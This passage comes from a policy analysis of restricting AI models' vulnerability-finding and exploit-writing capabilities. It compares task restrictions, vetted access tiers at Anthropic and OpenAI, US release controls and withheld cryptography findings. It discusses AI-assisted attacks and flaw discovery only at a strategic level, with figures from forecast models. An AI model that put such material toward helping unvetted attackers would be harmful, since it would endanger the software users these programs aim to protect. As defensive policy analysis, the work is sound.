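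Few legitimate users need to attack many networks without the owners' permission, so defenders would lose little from the second restriction. But it would achieve little against an exploit that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did in 2017. It would help more where the attacker needs a model to make decisions inside each network, such as which files to steal.

Restricting the last two tasks harms defenders more. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders use exploits mainly to show which flaws matter and to justify fixing them. A permanent ban on using the model to find flaws would leave defenders exposed to anyone who searches without it. Defenders gain from restricting flaw-finding only if they can use the model while attackers can't.

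In the forecast model, a six-month head start in finding flaws saves 117 flaw-years. A six-month restriction on patch conversion would save only about 36, assuming it stops attackers from using each newly disclosed flaw for the first half of its 73-day patching period. Patch conversion should therefore rank first only if attackers do at least three times as much harm with a public flaw as with a secret one over the same period. This is plausible for criminals, given how quickly six groups took up the BeyondTrust flaw. But much of a flaw's value to spies comes from nobody else knowing about it, so a head start in finding flaws should come first against them.

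Early evidence on attacks doesn't show whether restricting AI models from turning patches into exploits would help. When VulnCheck did its study, attackers had exploited one of the 126 Project Glasswing findings that had a published CVE entry, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Perhaps few attackers had a model that could turn the patches into exploits. But if most of those flaws didn't interest attackers, the restriction would have made no difference.

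The ranking can be tested better once anyone can download a model that reliably produces working exploits. If the ranking is right, attacks in the first weeks after a patch should then increase, while the number of exploited zero-days in phones should change little. A large rise in phone zero-days would mean that restrictions had been stopping more capable attackers than the price data suggest. If neither kind of attack increased, the restrictions had probably not been stopping anyone.

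### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. A run that cost $15 with Opus 4.6 would cost $75, so price would also restrict access for projects with no budget.

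In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, after the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave priority to software that many other people depend on, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The program's roughly 200 members made up at most one in a thousand of these. Their fixes reach many people outside the program, but early access does not help secure software that no member searches for flaws.

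A week later Anthropic announced a public version of the model, Fable 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this version restricted tasks instead of users, blocking security work that could serve either attack or defense. In August the company added a third approach, which gives customers the model's results but not direct access to it. They can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. Because a suggested patch still shows where the flaw is, the approach is safest when only the code's maintainers receive the patch.

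In October Anthropic reorganized its program for security professionals into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, checking suspected flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
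| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The tiers match part of the ranking, since checking a suspected flaw requires less vetting than writing an exploit. But they don't distinguish an exploit for a flaw patched last week from one for a flaw that everyone fixed years ago, although the first is much more dangerous.

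OpenAI opened its program to more people early on. It began by monitoring its models for suspicious activity and inviting researchers who needed a more permissive model to apply for access. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also gave the model to US and British government testers. GPT-5.5 refused fewer requests from approved defenders, but OpenAI still restricted requests that could enable real-world harm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the wider release of GPT-6 Astra in September, it again limited the strongest cybersecurity features to trusted testers at first.

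A larger program lets more defenders use the head start but also gives attackers more chances to join. If one applicant in 1,000 intends to misuse the model (an invented rate), a program with 50 members probably won't include one, while a program with 5,000 will include about five unless the checks catch them. Larger programs therefore need good monitoring after admission. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data for this purpose.

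### Government controls on release

The US government has used both voluntary access and legal orders. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order bars using this part to create a mandatory license for new models.

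An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. By the head-start formula, 30 days of searching would remove no flaws and 90 days would remove about 5%. The government's window is thus more useful for testing a model and choosing who gets it next than for repairing software. The order may do more for repair by telling agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to prevent duplicate searches, confirm flaws and help distribute patches.

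Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls this unprecedented. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

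Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that other public models could already do what Anthropic believed had worried the government. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It has an obvious commercial interest in that position, but its second objection matters for any restriction, because restricting one model barely hinders an attacker who can use an equally good public one.

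The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, GovConWire reports. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. The suspension's effect on attacks can't be measured because it was too short and other models were too widely available. Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The directive excluded foreign defenders, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it would not have barred American criminals.

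Later in June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could regard such requests as voluntary. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

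The government reportedly finished its framework in August but hasn't published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The answer to the second question affects the head start, because a restriction that delays access for an ally's defenders also delays their fixes. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had access to Mythos Preview by June under Project Glasswing (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

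### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Companies can also withhold what a model has found. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

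Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help.

The December weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users have to move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own moves to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Keeping the weaknesses secret helps only if nobody else finds them before users have moved. At RAND's loss rate of 0.145 a year, the chance that someone finds them by the end of June 2027 is about 8%. At the illustrative rate of 2 a year for AI-assisted searching, it is 68%. For an organization that needs three years, the chances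 at those two rates are 35% and nearly 100%. Both rates describe software flaws, not mathematical weaknesses, so these figures only illustrate how much a slow move could matter.

The companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, other laboratories with similar models could probably find them soon. The announcement may also encourage rivals to look, but without it most organizations would have had little reason to hurry. The statement names no algorithms, which helps attackers less but also makes it harder for a company with a small staff to decide which systems to move first.

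### Objections to restricting access

Many defenders can't get the best tools, and AI companies now help decide who can. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new center of power in the security industry. The harm from being denied access depends on what the defender does. A rural hospital doesn't need Mythos to search Windows for vulnerabilities if Microsoft is already doing so, but it does need someone to install the patches. Murphy and Stone report that companies which neglect security tend to raise their spending sharply only after a successful attack, so a head start of a few months with a model would do little for them. Locking out the maker of a widely used firewall is worse, because only that company can fix the product for all its customers.

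Relying on a few AI companies is also risky. Pesoli and colleagues argue that it leaves defenders vulnerable on price, access and independence. The June suspension supports their argument, since security teams around the world lost two models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. They could keep an open-weight model as a backup, though it would be less capable, and attackers would also benefit as open-weight models improved.

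Controls on closed models also can't restrict open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. US law may offer few of these. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models. This weakens the case for permanent restrictions, but a temporary one can still be useful if defenders use the time to get fixes installed.

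Defense is also hard to separate from attack when both may need the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Its October tiers avoid part of the problem by basing access on who the user is and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. But individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't list exploit development among its permitted work. An independent researcher seeking Apple's $2 million reward for a full exploit chain may therefore have to work for an approved organization or use another company's model.

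Vetting also takes time that defenders may not have. The mass attacks on PaperCut users came four days after disclosure. Red Team Access aims to answer applications within two weeks, so a company that applied only after such a disclosure would probably get an answer too late.
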